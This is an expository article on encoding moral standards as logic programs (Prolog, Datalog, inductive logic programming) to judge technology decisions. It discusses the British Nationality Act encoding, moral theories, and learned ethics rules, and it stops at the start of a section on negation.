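# Logic programs that assess the moral worth of technology decisions

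## How a logic program reaches a moral verdict

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel built Prolog, the best-known language for such programs, in Marseille in 1972, and people have since used it for grammar, databases and law. For about twenty years, a smaller group of computer scientists and philosophers has applied Prolog and related languages to ethics. They write a moral standard as rules and describe an act as facts, and the computer works out whether the act meets the standard.

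These logic programs assess decisions about technology, such as a company's decision to build or sell a product, or a school's or hospital's decision to adopt it. Correa da Silva (2026), in *Formal Assessment of the Moral Worth of Artificial Intelligence*, judges decisions about AI products with a Prolog program whose standard is Stoic virtue, and counts designers, developers, vendors and users among the people whose conduct a program like this could assess. The reason for writing one is that people have found the many existing policies for responsible AI hard to put into practice. A policy can call for safe or fair products without defining "safe" or "fair", but a programmer has to define them, at least well enough to write the code, before the program can run. The result is an encoding, a particular logic program that expresses a particular ethical standard.

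### Facts, rules and queries

Suppose a firm has one rule for releasing software: a product is acceptable if somebody has tested it and it has no known defect. The firm has tested a product called "app". The rule and this fact take one line of Prolog each.

```
tested(app).
acceptable(P) :- tested(P), not known_defect(P).
```

The first line is a fact, which the program takes as true without deriving it. The second is a rule, or clause. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and the capital P is a variable that can stand for any product. The words `tested`, `acceptable` and `known_defect` are predicates, and their only meaning within the program comes from the facts and rules. If `acceptable` were replaced with `purple` throughout, every derivation would still work. The moral content lies in how people read the words and use the answer.

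To get a verdict, someone puts a query to the program:

```
?- acceptable(app).
```

Prolog answers a query by trying to derive it, working backwards from the conclusion.

1. It searches for a fact or rule whose conclusion matches `acceptable(app)`. The rule matches once P stands for `app`.
2. The rule has two conditions. The first, `tested(app)`, matches the fact on line one.
3. The second is `not known_defect(app)`. Prolog puts the `not` aside and tries to derive `known_defect(app)`. No fact states it and no rule concludes it, so the attempt fails, and because it fails the condition with `not` succeeds.
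4. Both conditions hold, and the answer is yes.

These steps make up the derivation. Now suppose a tester finds that the app leaks customers' addresses, and adds a line:

```
known_defect(app).
```

The same query now fails at step 3. Prolog can derive `known_defect(app)`, so the condition with `not` fails, and since no other rule leads to `acceptable(app)`, the answer is no. Adding one piece of information reversed the verdict, even though the rule stayed the same and no fact was deleted.

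(Anyone who wants to run this should know that most Prolog systems write `not` as `\+`, and that by default they stop with an error at a predicate the program nowhere defines. A line declaring `known_defect` as "dynamic" cures that.)

Step 3 handles `not` through negation as failure, which means the program treats "not p" as true when it cannot derive p. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), the conclusion of such a rule is true if its plain conditions are true and the conditions under `not` can safely be treated as false. The closed-world assumption makes this safe by counting as false whatever is neither stated nor derivable. People make the same assumption when they read a railway timetable and conclude that there is no train at 3:15 because none is listed.

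A timetable is complete or nearly so, but a firm's file on its own product may not be, and then the assumption that anything unrecorded is false starts to matter morally. The same program answers no to the query `acceptable(camera)`, although nobody has found anything wrong with the camera, because the program contains no fact about testing it. A "no" can therefore mean either that the product failed the standard or that nobody recorded the relevant fact, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Missing facts can also lead to an unwarranted "yes", because a firm that never looks for defects satisfies `not known_defect(P)` as easily as one that looked hard and found none.

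Whoever writes the rule therefore also decides who bears the burden of proof. In the two-line program the firm has to show testing, while freedom from defects comes as a presumption. A stricter author could have written this instead:

```
acceptable(P) :- tested(P), cleared_of_defects(P).
```

Under this version, a product that nobody knows anything about meets neither condition. Both rules are plausible ways to encode "tested and without known defects", and a reader could easily miss the difference, but the second seems much better for a medical device.

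The reversal of the verdict also shows that reasoning with `not`, in the sense above, is non-monotonic, meaning that new facts can take old conclusions away. Classical logic, which mathematics uses, is monotonic, so a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), people reason non-monotonically whenever they reserve the right to retract a conclusion given further information, as doctors do with a diagnosis. Most moral judgements about products seem to be of this sort, since "It is fine to sell this" usually means that it is fine as far as anyone knows.

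It is always clear which conclusions follow from a program this small. Rules that depend on their own negation can make this unclear, and logicians have developed stratified programs and answer sets to address this problem.

### Rules that people can dispute

Logic programs are declarative, meaning that the programmer states what holds under which conditions and the computer finds the steps. In most other languages the programmer writes the steps, and a reader has to work out the moral standard from them. Dyoub and colleagues think this is a large part of logic programming's appeal for ethics. Ethicists have always stated their theories and dilemmas in declarative form and used formal and informal logic to argue about them. Ethical rules are also mostly default rules, which allow exceptions, and a non-monotonic logic can represent a default and its exceptions without the contradiction that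 classical logic would produce.

A more practical advantage is that someone who dislikes the verdict on the app can read the rule and say what is wrong with it. For example, if the vendor did its own testing and a critic thinks this should not count, the critic can propose replacing `tested(P)` with `independently_tested(P)`. Everyone can then see what the new standard demands and which products it would exclude. A statistical model that has learned its verdicts from thousands of examples has no such explicit rule for a critic to amend.

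Each verdict also comes with its derivation. Dyoub and colleagues want a system to be able to report that it produced an output "because x,y,z", and the derivation supplies those reasons. Here, the app is unacceptable because the rule excludes products with known defects and the file contains one. They point to banks, which often have a legal duty to tell customers why they refused them credit, and to doctors, who may have to defend a recommendation in court. A derivation shows that the verdict follows from the rules and facts, but not that the rules are right or the facts are true. It would still be valid if the tester had examined the wrong app.

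### Three families of moral theory

"Tested and without known defects" is a rule of thumb. Authors who want a standard with some claim to be moral usually turn to one of three families of ethical theory. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) introduces all three with an example in which some teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway and a woman helps him. Everybody agrees that she acted well, but each family of theory gives a different reason.

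Duty ethics, or deontology, judges an act by whether it conforms to moral rules. On this view, the woman did right because there is a duty to help people in distress. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) summarises the best-known version, Immanuel Kant's, as holding that an act is permissible only if everyone could adopt the principle behind it without contradiction. Duties suit a rule language up to a point, but they conflict, and every exception makes a rule longer.

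In consequence ethics, or consequentialism, an act is right or wrong because of its results. On this view, the woman did right because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave the view its classic form, in which people should maximise pleasure and minimise pain. A program that encodes it needs facts about what an act will cause, and usually numbers for how good or bad those effects are. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this family comparatively objective because it doesn't rely on subjective accounts of virtue or of obedience to principle. That may be too generous, since Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide which consequences to include and how to measure well-being, and that a different measure can give a different answer.

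Virtue ethics starts from the person, while the other families start from the act. On this view, the woman's act was good because it displayed benevolence and courage. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes virtue ethics as concerned with whether a person deserves praise or blame and whether their life is worth living. The tradition goes back to Socrates, Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics. Correa da Silva lists four Stoic cardinal virtues: prudence, perseverance, temperance and justice.

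The choice of family determines which facts the program needs. Suppose the firm with the leaking app sells it anyway. An encoding of duties might depend on whether the firm told buyers about the leak. A consequentialist encoding would need an estimate of how many people the leak will hurt, how badly, and what good the app does for everyone else. A virtue encoding would need facts about the people who made the decision and their motives, and those facts are the hardest to obtain.

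Readers cannot always tell from a finished program which moral theory its author held. Some consequentialists recommend following general rules because they think people are better off when those rules are generally accepted. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a program based on this view may contain exactly the same rules as a Kantian one. The two programs would differ in why their authors chose the rules and in what would count as a reason to change them.

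### Permissibility and moral worth

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. He does so because it is good for business, as a reputation for cheating would drive customers away. Kant doesn't object to the price, but he argues that the shopkeeper earns no moral credit for it, since he would have charged the same whether or not honesty mattered to him.

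Two questions come apart here. Permissibility is whether an act may be done, whatever the agent's reason for doing it. Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for a right act, and that depends on why the agent did it. Charging a fair price is permissible, and the shopkeeper's doing so has no moral worth. A program can mark the difference, provided that it has a fact about motive:

```
permissible(D) :- fair_price(D).
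moral_worth(A, D) :- permissible(D), motive(A, D, duty).

fair_price(sale).
motive(shopkeeper, sale, profit).
```

A stands for the agent and D for the deed. The query `permissible(sale)` succeeds, but `moral_worth(shopkeeper, sale)` fails. The second query would still fail if we deleted the last line, leaving no recorded motive, because under the closed-world assumption an unknown motive counts the same as a selfish one.

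Researchers sometimes conflate whether an action is permissible with whether it has moral worth. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that labels lies and truths "permissible" or "impermissible" under several moral theories. Under its Kantian theory, the label depends on whether speakers believe what they say and whether they mean harm, so permissibility depends directly on the speaker's state of mind. Correa da Silva ties an action's moral worth to its justification and motivation, then counts any action that lacks the right ones as immoral. Taken literally, this makes it immoral for Kant's shopkeeper to charge a fair price out of self-interest, which is a much harsher judgment than Kant's own. It is more natural to say that the shopkeeper did the right thing but deserves no praise for it.

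The shopkeeper's case applies to companies. Correa da Silva expects businesses to want some advantage in return for good conduct, and suggests that virtue may help a firm last longer. Even if it does, a vendor that prices fairly in order to last longer is acting out of self-interest, as the shopkeeper did.

### Guiding machines and judging people

The literature on ethics in logic programs mixes two uses. In one, which is machine ethics in the usual sense, the program guides a machine's own acts. For example, EthEl, a system described in a review by Dyoub and colleagues, takes ethical duties into account when reminding a patient to take medication. More recently, *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) puts six virtues for AI into a small Prolog engine so that a language system responds with suitable caution when it is uncertain.

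In the other use, the program assesses what people decide about a technology. The machine itself may contain no ethical rules. Correa da Silva argued in 2025 that tools generally have no ethical value, but the actions of the people who design, use and own them do. Only a tool made for one specialised purpose, such as a weapon, inherits the value of that purpose. On this view, asking whether a chatbot is ethical is shorthand for asking about somebody's conduct. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) similarly applies virtue ethics to developers, researchers and organisations, looking for honesty, humility and prudence in them, though it does not use a logic program.

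Most of the earlier work is of the first kind. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 49 papers describing 48 systems and found that most of the papers were about selecting or carrying out an action. About 15 per cent only judged a situation and left a human to act. That is the nearest available figure for the second kind, but it includes systems that judge medical or military dilemmas as well as any that assess technology. It may also understate the second kind, because the survey searched for "machine ethics" and close synonyms, which would miss a paper about company decisions. Some systems fall in between. MedEthEx, another system in Dyoub and colleagues' review, advises people facing medical dilemmas, so its verdicts bear on human decisions, though not on decisions to build or buy a technology.

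The methods of machine ethics carry over to technology decisions because a rule takes a description of an act and returns a verdict, regardless of who will act. The rule for `acceptable(P)` would be the same whether its answer unlocked a robot's arm or went into a memo to the board. Both uses require writing exceptions, ranking duties and tracing consequences, and machine ethicists have worked on these problems for longer. Logic was also the most common technique among the systems in the survey, so there is a fair amount of work to borrow from.

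Judging a company's decision differs in some ways from judging a robot's. A robot gets many of its facts from sensors, whereas the facts about a product launch come from people, some of whom would like the launch to be approved. Time matters less, since a board can wait a day for a verdict when a robot often cannot. It also makes more sense to ask about motive. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no system that used virtue ethics alone, and one difficulty they give is that it is hard to say what a machine's character would be, or whether it has one. The people who run a company do have characters and motives, though these may be hard to encode.

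## Turning laws, codes and judged cases into rules

To judge product decisions with a logic program, a programmer needs a standard to encode. Correa da Silva took his from a philosophical theory, Stoic virtue. Others have started from statutes, professional codes of ethics, the guidelines for responsible AI that companies and public bodies publish, or cases that people have already judged. Some of these sources are worded much more definitely than others, and the vaguer the wording, the more the programmer has to invent. They also differ in whether anyone has the authority to settle what an unclear word means and to amend the text when it works badly. Statutes do well on both wording and authority, and in 1983 a group at Imperial College London tried to find out how far a programmer could get with one.

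### The British Nationality Act

The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe how they translated most of it into the logic of Prolog. They chose this Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained, and too new to have any case law.

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if the father or mother was, at the time of the birth, a British citizen or settled in the country. A first attempt at the part about citizen parents might look like this:

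```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, D), act_in_force(D),
              parent(Z, X), citizen_on(Z, D).
```

X is the child, Z is a parent, and D is the date of birth. A second rule would cover parents who are settled in the country.

The rule is a fair rendering of section 1(1), but the rest of the Act required changes to it. Section 1(3) gives some people a right to register as citizens if they are not already citizens under the earlier subsections, so the group rewrote the conclusions of its rules to record when and under which section somebody became a citizen. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. Under the Act, a man counts as "father" only of his legitimate children, so he can become a child's father years after the birth. The group therefore had to change "parent of" to "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that mentioned parents.

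Sergot and colleagues admit that this trial and error would be bad practice in ordinary programming, because a programmer should derive the code from a specification. They argue that a formalised law is closer to a specification than to a program. It resembles the axioms of a mathematical theory, and mathematicians have no rigorous way to derive axioms either. Changes still became harder as the number of rules grew. Once there were hundreds, the ease of making a change was "largely a matter of luck" and usually depended on whether somebody had picked a convenient predicate at the start.

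Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The untranslated pages mostly concern amendments to other laws, offences, and decisions at the discretion of the Secretary of State. The translation has about 500 rules, but only about 150 of them, on how people acquire citizenship, ran on the group's microcomputer, which had 128 kilobytes of memory.

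When the program reaches a condition that no rule defines, it prompts the user. In a sample session, the user wants to know whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Most prompts are for plain facts, such as where Peter was born, who his father is and whether Peter ever renounced his citizenship. The answer to the user's question is yes, under section 1(1), and the user can call up the rule behind each step.

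The Act leaves some phrases undefined, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". The group assumed that these conditions hold and attached them to the answer as provisos, so that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. They handled official discretion similarly. The Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years, so a separate rule covers the longer period and adds the condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it. An encoding of ethics can use both methods. If a firm's standard requires "adequate" testing, the program can return "acceptable, provided that the safety officer finds the testing adequate", which seems more honest than using a numerical threshold that nobody believes is right.

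The hardest passage was section 1(2), which treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Suppose a programmer writes this as "not (not born to a qualifying parent)" and handles both negations by failure. Nobody knows who the parents are, so the program cannot derive that the infant has a qualifying parent. It concludes that the infant has none, takes the contrary as shown, and denies citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result. The inner "not" needs positive evidence about the parents, which the group eventually got from the user.

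Sergot and colleagues also found a gap in the law. If somebody later identifies both parents and neither qualified, the program withdraws its conclusion and the child is no longer a citizen. The drafters don't seem to have foreseen this, as the Act makes no provision for it. Translating a standard into rules can therefore be useful even if nobody relies on the program's verdicts. Sergot and colleagues thought that executable rules could help people draft and redraft legislation, and Home Office officials who had worked on the Act made a similar observation at a demonstration in January 1984.

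### What the critics objected to

Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to a law school, attacked this line of work in the 1980s and restates his case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). In one objection, about logic, he cites the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that "if … then" is a "definitely wrong" reading of the corresponding logical symbol. This seems to matter little here, because the program uses its rules only to draw conclusions from conditions that hold, and "if" in ordinary English also allows that step.

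Leith's objection about law is more serious. Judges interpret legislation in a social context, and he thinks that formalizing legislation removes its essential content. He adds that people who looked closely at supposedly working legal expert systems generally found that nobody used them and that they were not much different from "a list of boxes to tick". Sergot and colleagues had said clearly that they were trying only to apply written rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. That answers Leith's objection for their own experiment, but it doesn't help someone who takes the program's output as legal advice.

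According to *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, only courts and tribunals can decide with authority what the Act's vague terms mean, so a user's own reading of "good character" may lead to an answer that no court would accept. The program also leaves out case law and other laws that may affect the Act.

In *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues in the Imperial College group concede that the Nationality Act may have been unusually easy to formalise because it was relatively small, clear and self-contained. They also say that the group had settled for ad hoc solutions to difficult problems. The group next worked on some 600 pages of law on Supplementary Benefit, a British welfare payment. The clerks who applied this law worked from an official manual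 of similar length, and because different people maintained the two texts, nobody could guarantee that they agreed. A programmer who encodes a company's ethics policy may well face the same problem if the staff follow a separate handbook.

Later projects have changed how people translate law into rules. *Catala* (2021), a programming language for statutes, uses literate programming, which puts the legal text and the code side by side. Researchers now also have language models draft formal versions of legal provisions, as in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026). With either method, someone still has to decide what "good character" covers.

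### Professional codes, AI guidelines and theories

Statutes don't answer many of the questions people have about a product decision. A firm can legally mislead its customers, for example. For cases like this, programmers could start from the codes of ethics that professions write for their own members, as van Otterlo (2018) proposes in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*. He would formalise the code first and use machine learning only to fill in what it leaves open. Many AI researchers hope that machines will learn values by observing people, but van Otterlo thinks this is hard in complicated domains and unnecessary where people have already agreed on their values and written them down. A code is also public, so people outside the profession know what behaviour to expect. He calls it a "fully transparent bias", in contrast to the hidden biases of most algorithms.

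Van Otterlo's main examples come from archives and libraries, which control access to information much as Google and Facebook do. The 2012 code of the Society of American Archivists calls for archives to be open to everyone, subject to the law and to the rights of individuals, creators, owners and users. If an archive wants to digitise the records of a mass observation project from the 1960s and 1970s, openness favours putting them online, but the people who appear in them have a claim to privacy. A programmer needs to know which consideration takes priority, and the code as he quotes it gives general guidance but doesn't settle this.

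Another of van Otterlo's cases concerns equal access to archives. Well-funded researchers have an advantage if searching an archive takes a lot of time, and an archivist who gives more help to the better scholars makes access even less equal. Van Otterlo writes a small numerical program for a related dilemma, over who may publish a document first, but its numbers do not come from the archivists' code of ethics.

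In the library example, a 2001 experiment, researchers posed as members of the public and asked librarians for information on necrophilia, photographs of dead people and how to commit suicide. Most librarians were not shocked and treated these as ordinary requests. Van Otterlo compares the librarians with Facebook, which tries to predict which users are at risk of suicide so that it can intervene. Facebook decides alone how to do this and only partly discloses its intentions, whereas librarians follow simple, open guidelines.

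This is good evidence that a code makes conduct predictable, but it doesn't show that the conduct is right. Somebody could see that the librarians had followed their guidelines and still think that a person asking about suicide needed more than a book. Van Otterlo acknowledges that such strict adherence may cause ethical problems for some people.

Codes also carry less authority than statutes. A professional body can amend its code and discipline members who break it, but it considers its members' interests as well as the public's. Van Otterlo leaves open which code to use when a profession has several. The problem is worse for a company that sells a medical chatbot, since it may employ engineers, marketers and nurses, and no single code covers them all.

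Guidelines for AI are usually vaguer than professional codes. Google published its AI principles after employees protested about its work for the Pentagon, and Dyoub and colleagues note that these principles are open to interpretation. Google can also rewrite them, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The European Commission's expert group has published guidelines for trustworthy AI, but companies follow them voluntarily. Words like "accountability" and "inclusiveness" need intermediate rules that connect them to particular products.

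Philosophical theories vary more than laws and codes in how definite they are. Classical utilitarianism has a precise form, but people have to find the quantities. Virtue theories consist almost entirely of words like "temperate" and "just", which need interpretation in every case. No theory has a court or a legislature to settle disputes about it. Kant and Benjamin Constant disagreed in the 1790s over whether it is wrong to lie even to save a friend from a murderer, and philosophers have argued about it ever since. But a theory can provide a reason to say that a law or a code is wrong. For a company's decisions, it probably makes sense to encode the relevant statute first, add a professional code where the statute doesn't apply, and use a theory to argue about whatever is left.

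### A shared vocabulary

Before writing rules for verdicts, a programmer can define the terms for describing cases. Computer scientists call such a formal vocabulary an ontology. It lists classes of things and the relations between them, with axioms that constrain how these can be combined. *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) presents an ontology for applied ethics. One part covers ethical theories and principles, and the other covers events, with classes for agents, actions, consequences and intentions.

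They test ApplE on the case of a doctor who prescribes thirty tablets of OxyContin, a powerful opioid, to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor wants to spare the patient repeated visits, but the quantity is against policy and the patient becomes addicted. In ApplE's terms, the doctor is an active agent, the prescription is an action, and pain relief and addiction are its consequences. These classifications don't determine whether the doctor did wrong. One axiom requires every morally right action to uphold at least one ethical principle, but an action can uphold a principle and still be wrong, as they think this one was.

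The axiom about moral theories needs a closer look:

Consequentialism ⊓ Deontology ⊓ Virtue ⊑ ⊥

The sign ⊓ stands for the overlap of classes, and "⊑ ⊥" means that the overlap is empty. Aijaz and colleagues gloss this as meaning that the three have nothing in common, but the axiom is weaker than that. It only rules out a single thing that belongs to all three classes at once. Somebody could file a consequentialist theory that recommends general rules under both Consequentialism and Deontology, and a program that checks the ontology for contradictions would find none. To exclude every overlap, the ontology would need three axioms:

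- Consequentialism ⊓ Deontology ⊑ ⊥
- Deontology ⊓ Virtue ⊑ ⊥
- Consequentialism ⊓ Virtue ⊑ ⊥

Each of these is strictly stronger than the original axiom. The original may be better, because mixed theories exist and people will want to classify them.

ApplE also contains rules that decide cases. The rule for the opioid example multiplies scores for a consequence's severity, utility and duration, then adds scores for the agent's intention, a principle violated and a principle upheld. An action with a total below zero counts as morally wrong, as the doctor's action does. Adding scores for intentions to scores for consequences assumes a substantial moral theory that neither Kant nor Bentham would accept.

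Another problem with the scoring rule is that it has only one variable for the consequence, so it scores each consequence separately and never adds the pain relief and the addiction together. One sufficiently bad consequence could therefore make an act wrong no matter how much good the act also did. A programmer can adopt ApplE's vocabulary without using its scores.

### Words that new cases can stretch

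A vocabulary can classify "harm" as a kind of consequence without establishing what counts as harm. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called language open-textured because the meaning of a general word does not settle whether it applies in some cases. *Is Computer Ethics Computable?* (Lanzarone and Gobbo, 2008) retells one of his examples, in which a father tells his son that all men and boys must take off their hats before entering a church. Another father takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch. The rule does not settle whether a hood is a hat, and the son who watches has to work out which parts of his father's behaviour matter. Hart thought that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable because people cannot foresee every case.

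Sellers face the same difficulty. Suppose a seller has a rule that a sale is unfair if the customer was under pressure and cannot easily undo the purchase. A salesman who blocks the door is clearly applying pressure, and a price tag clearly isn't. It is less clear whether an online countdown to the end of an "offer" counts as pressure if it restarts whenever the customer reloads the page.

Lanzarone and Gobbo suggest that a program can learn to connect such words to concrete facts from earlier cases. The technique they describe first is explanation-based learning. It needs some background rules, a case, and a list of "operational" predicates, meaning words that people can apply directly to the facts. For the shop, the background rules might be these:

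```
unfair(S) :- pressured(S), hard_to_undo(S).
pressured(S) :- false_deadline(S).
hard_to_undo(S) :- no_refund(S).
```

The case is the sale of a vacuum cleaner with a false deadline and no refund, and the operational predicates are `false_deadline` and `no_refund`. The learning program first derives that the sale was unfair. It then keeps the conditions at the bottom of the derivation, replaces the vacuum cleaner with a variable, and produces a new rule:

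```
unfair(S) :- false_deadline(S), no_refund(S).
```

An employee can apply this rule by looking at the web page and the terms of sale, without considering what "pressure" means. But the new rule adds nothing logically, since it already followed from the other three. Before the learning began, somebody had decided that a false deadline is pressure.

Suppose another shop writes "only two left" when its warehouse is full. Lanzarone and Gobbo's extended method could cover this case by using a hierarchy of concepts. If false deadlines and false scarcity both fall under "false urgency", the program could generalise the rule to that wider class, but only if a person has entered a fact that marks the generalisation as acceptable. The method is a good way to record and reuse an interpretation, but a person still has to make it. Their other method, learning by analogy, also depends on people to declare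 some of the correspondences, for example that two different relations are analogous.

Lanzarone and Gobbo conclude that computer ethics is probably not computable in general, but that at least part of it is, if programs supplement ethical rules with experience. They reason that no finite list of axioms seems able to capture computer ethics, "and therefore" it is un-computable. This doesn't follow if "computable" has its usual technical sense. The theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication has no finite list of axioms, yet a computer can determine whether any statement in it is true. Conversely, some theories with a short list of axioms are undecidable.

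Their conclusion is more plausible if it means that nobody can write a set of rules in advance that settles every case. Open texture does support that claim. If the meaning of "pressure" leaves open whether a new sales trick counts, there is no correct answer for a computer to find until somebody chooses one. A computer could then decide only the cases covered by existing definitions and earlier choices, and that set would grow as people made more choices.

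### Learning rules from judged cases

Unlike explanation-based learning, inductive logic programming (ILP) can find rules that don't follow from what the program already contains. The user supplies background knowledge B and sets of positive and negative examples. The computer then searches for a set of rules, called the hypothesis H, such that B and H together imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. To keep the search manageable, the user also declares which predicates may appear in the rules. This research continues in fields including law, where *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a logic programming tool for modelling, explaining and learning legal decisions.

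Inductive logic programming (ILP) appeals to people who work on ethics because it can learn from few examples, and experts seldom judge thousands of cases. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen used it in 2005 for MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical dilemmas. In the dilemma it handles, a patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended, and the worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. Each action gets a score from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on each of three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

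As Dyoub and colleagues explain, the system learns a relation `supersedes(A1, A2)`, which means that action A1 is preferable to action A2. Four cases with verdicts from ethicists were enough to produce a rule. In simplified form, it comes to this:

```
supersedes(try_again, accept) :- not_fully_autonomous, harm.
supersedes(try_again, accept) :- not_fully_autonomous, severe_loss_of_benefit.
```

The worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would harm the patient or seriously fail to benefit them. For example, if a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicine, the worker should try again, but if the refusal rests on long-standing religious beliefs, the worker should accept it.

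Given the range of scores, the Andersons and Armen counted 18 possible cases of this dilemma. The rule was learned from four of them and gave the answer that ethicists agreed on in the other 14. That is a good result from so few examples, but it covers only one type of dilemma, and someone must first judge how autonomous the patient is and express that as a number.

The Andersons published a more general tool, GenEth, in 2014. An ethicist describes a type of dilemma, then enters cases one at a time and says which action is preferable in each. The system revises its principle as cases are added. One of its domains is a car that can take control from the driver. The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. The Andersons trained it on six cases, including a driver who speeds towards a hospital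 with a passenger and one who fails to brake for a person in the road. The resulting principle is a list of alternative conditions, each specifying how much better or worse one action may do than the other on particular duties. One condition makes an action preferable if it does more to prevent imminent harm to people.

The Andersons tested GenEth by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85 per cent, and the lowest agreement rate for any one ethicist was 75 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions came from cases that GenEth had trained on. The test therefore shows mainly that other ethicists tend to share the trainer's verdicts, and is weaker evidence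 of how well the principles extend to new cases.

The example closest to product sales is a customer-service chatbot. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) starts with a rule that incorrect answers are unethical and uses an ILP program called ILED to learn the rest. A trainer enters a customer's question, the chatbot's answer, some facts about the answer, and a verdict. The verdicts are based on duties of honesty and truthfulness, and the learned rules may refer to a lack of supporting evidence, the spreading of false beliefs and the exploitation of emotions. The illustration has six cases, and most of the learning happens in the first four.

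1. The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. The trainer marks this unethical. ILED's first rule is `unethical(V) :- answer(V)`, which makes every answer unethical. It fits the only case so far.
2. The chatbot gives an answer that has supporting evidence, and the trainer marks it not unethical. ILED narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence.
3. The chatbot tells a customer that they will become fat without the product. This exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer marks it unethical. The rule stays as it is.
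4. The chatbot exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer marks this not unethical. ILED now has two rules:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not_support_evidence(V).
unethical(V) :- answer(V), spread_false_belief(V).
```

The fifth case involves neither exploitation nor a false belief, and it does not change the rules. The sixth has the same combination as the third, which the rule about false beliefs already covers.

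The trainer enters the predicate `not_support_evidence` as a fact, presumably after looking for evidence and finding none. If a programmer replaced it with `not support_evidence(V)`, using negation as failure, the program would classify the answers in cases four and five as unethical, because their records contain nothing about evidence. The trainer had marked both answers as not unethical.

Dyoub and colleagues ran only a small preliminary experiment, report no accuracy figures, and leave a test in real conversations to future work. Their example is more useful for showing how a learned rule depends on the person who judged the cases. They write that it is unethical to deliberately evoke fear or sadness to manipulate customers. Yet the trainer judged the answer in case four acceptable, although it exploited emotions, and because of that one label, neither of the two rules forbids manipulation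 that involves no falsehood. The trainer may have decided that mild emotional appeals are acceptable, or may have made a mistake, and the rules would be the same either way.

The list of permitted predicates also limits which rules ILED can learn. If no predicate records that a customer is a child, ILED cannot learn a rule that protects children, however many cases the trainer enters.

In their later paper, Dyoub and colleagues recommend that a consensus of ethicists approve any automatically generated ethical rules. Ethicists can do this because they can read the rules, but they will find it easier to spot a bad rule than a missing one. Suppose a company trains a program on its own past decisions to launch products. If its managers always approved products that were hard to cancel, the program will learn no rule against them, and a reviewer will notice the gap only by thinking of such a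 product and querying the program about it.

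## Choosing a logic and knowing what it can express

A programmer who has found a standard to encode still has to choose a language. The rule about false deadlines and refunds needs only "if" and "and". A rule with exceptions needs `not`, and a policy whose rules conflict may need a language in which a program can have several answers or none. Each addition lets the language express more standards but also makes programs slower or their answers harder to interpret, so the weakest language that can express the standard is usually the best choice.

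Languages differ in how their rules may use `not` and in whether they allow function symbols. A function symbol forms a name for one thing from the name of another, as in `next(monday)`. Datalog, which database researchers developed for queries, is logic programming without function symbols. A Datalog program therefore deals with a finite list of things, such as a firm's products and staff. The rule for `unfair(S)` is plain Datalog, and the rule for `acceptable(P)` is Datalog with negation. Prolog allows both negation and function symbols.

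### Rules without negation

Even without `not`, a program can work out who answers for a product:

```
responsible(X, P) :- built(X, P).
responsible(X, P) :- supervises(X, Y), responsible(Y, P).
```

The second rule is recursive, meaning that its conclusion also appears among its conditions. If an engineer built the app, she is responsible for it, and so are her manager, the manager's director, and so on through any number of ranks. A computer can find everyone responsible by starting with the facts, adding whatever the rules yield, and repeating until nothing new appears. The result is the program's least model. A model is a set of statements that satisfies every fact and rule, and the least model contains only the statements that follow from the program.

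The computer scientists Chandra and Harel showed that rules like these can express some queries that first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", cannot, and that first-order logic can express some queries that these rules cannot. For example, rules without negation cannot pick out the products that have no known defect, because a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one. For the same reason, they cannot express any rule with an exception, and most moral rules have exceptions.

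### Negation in levels

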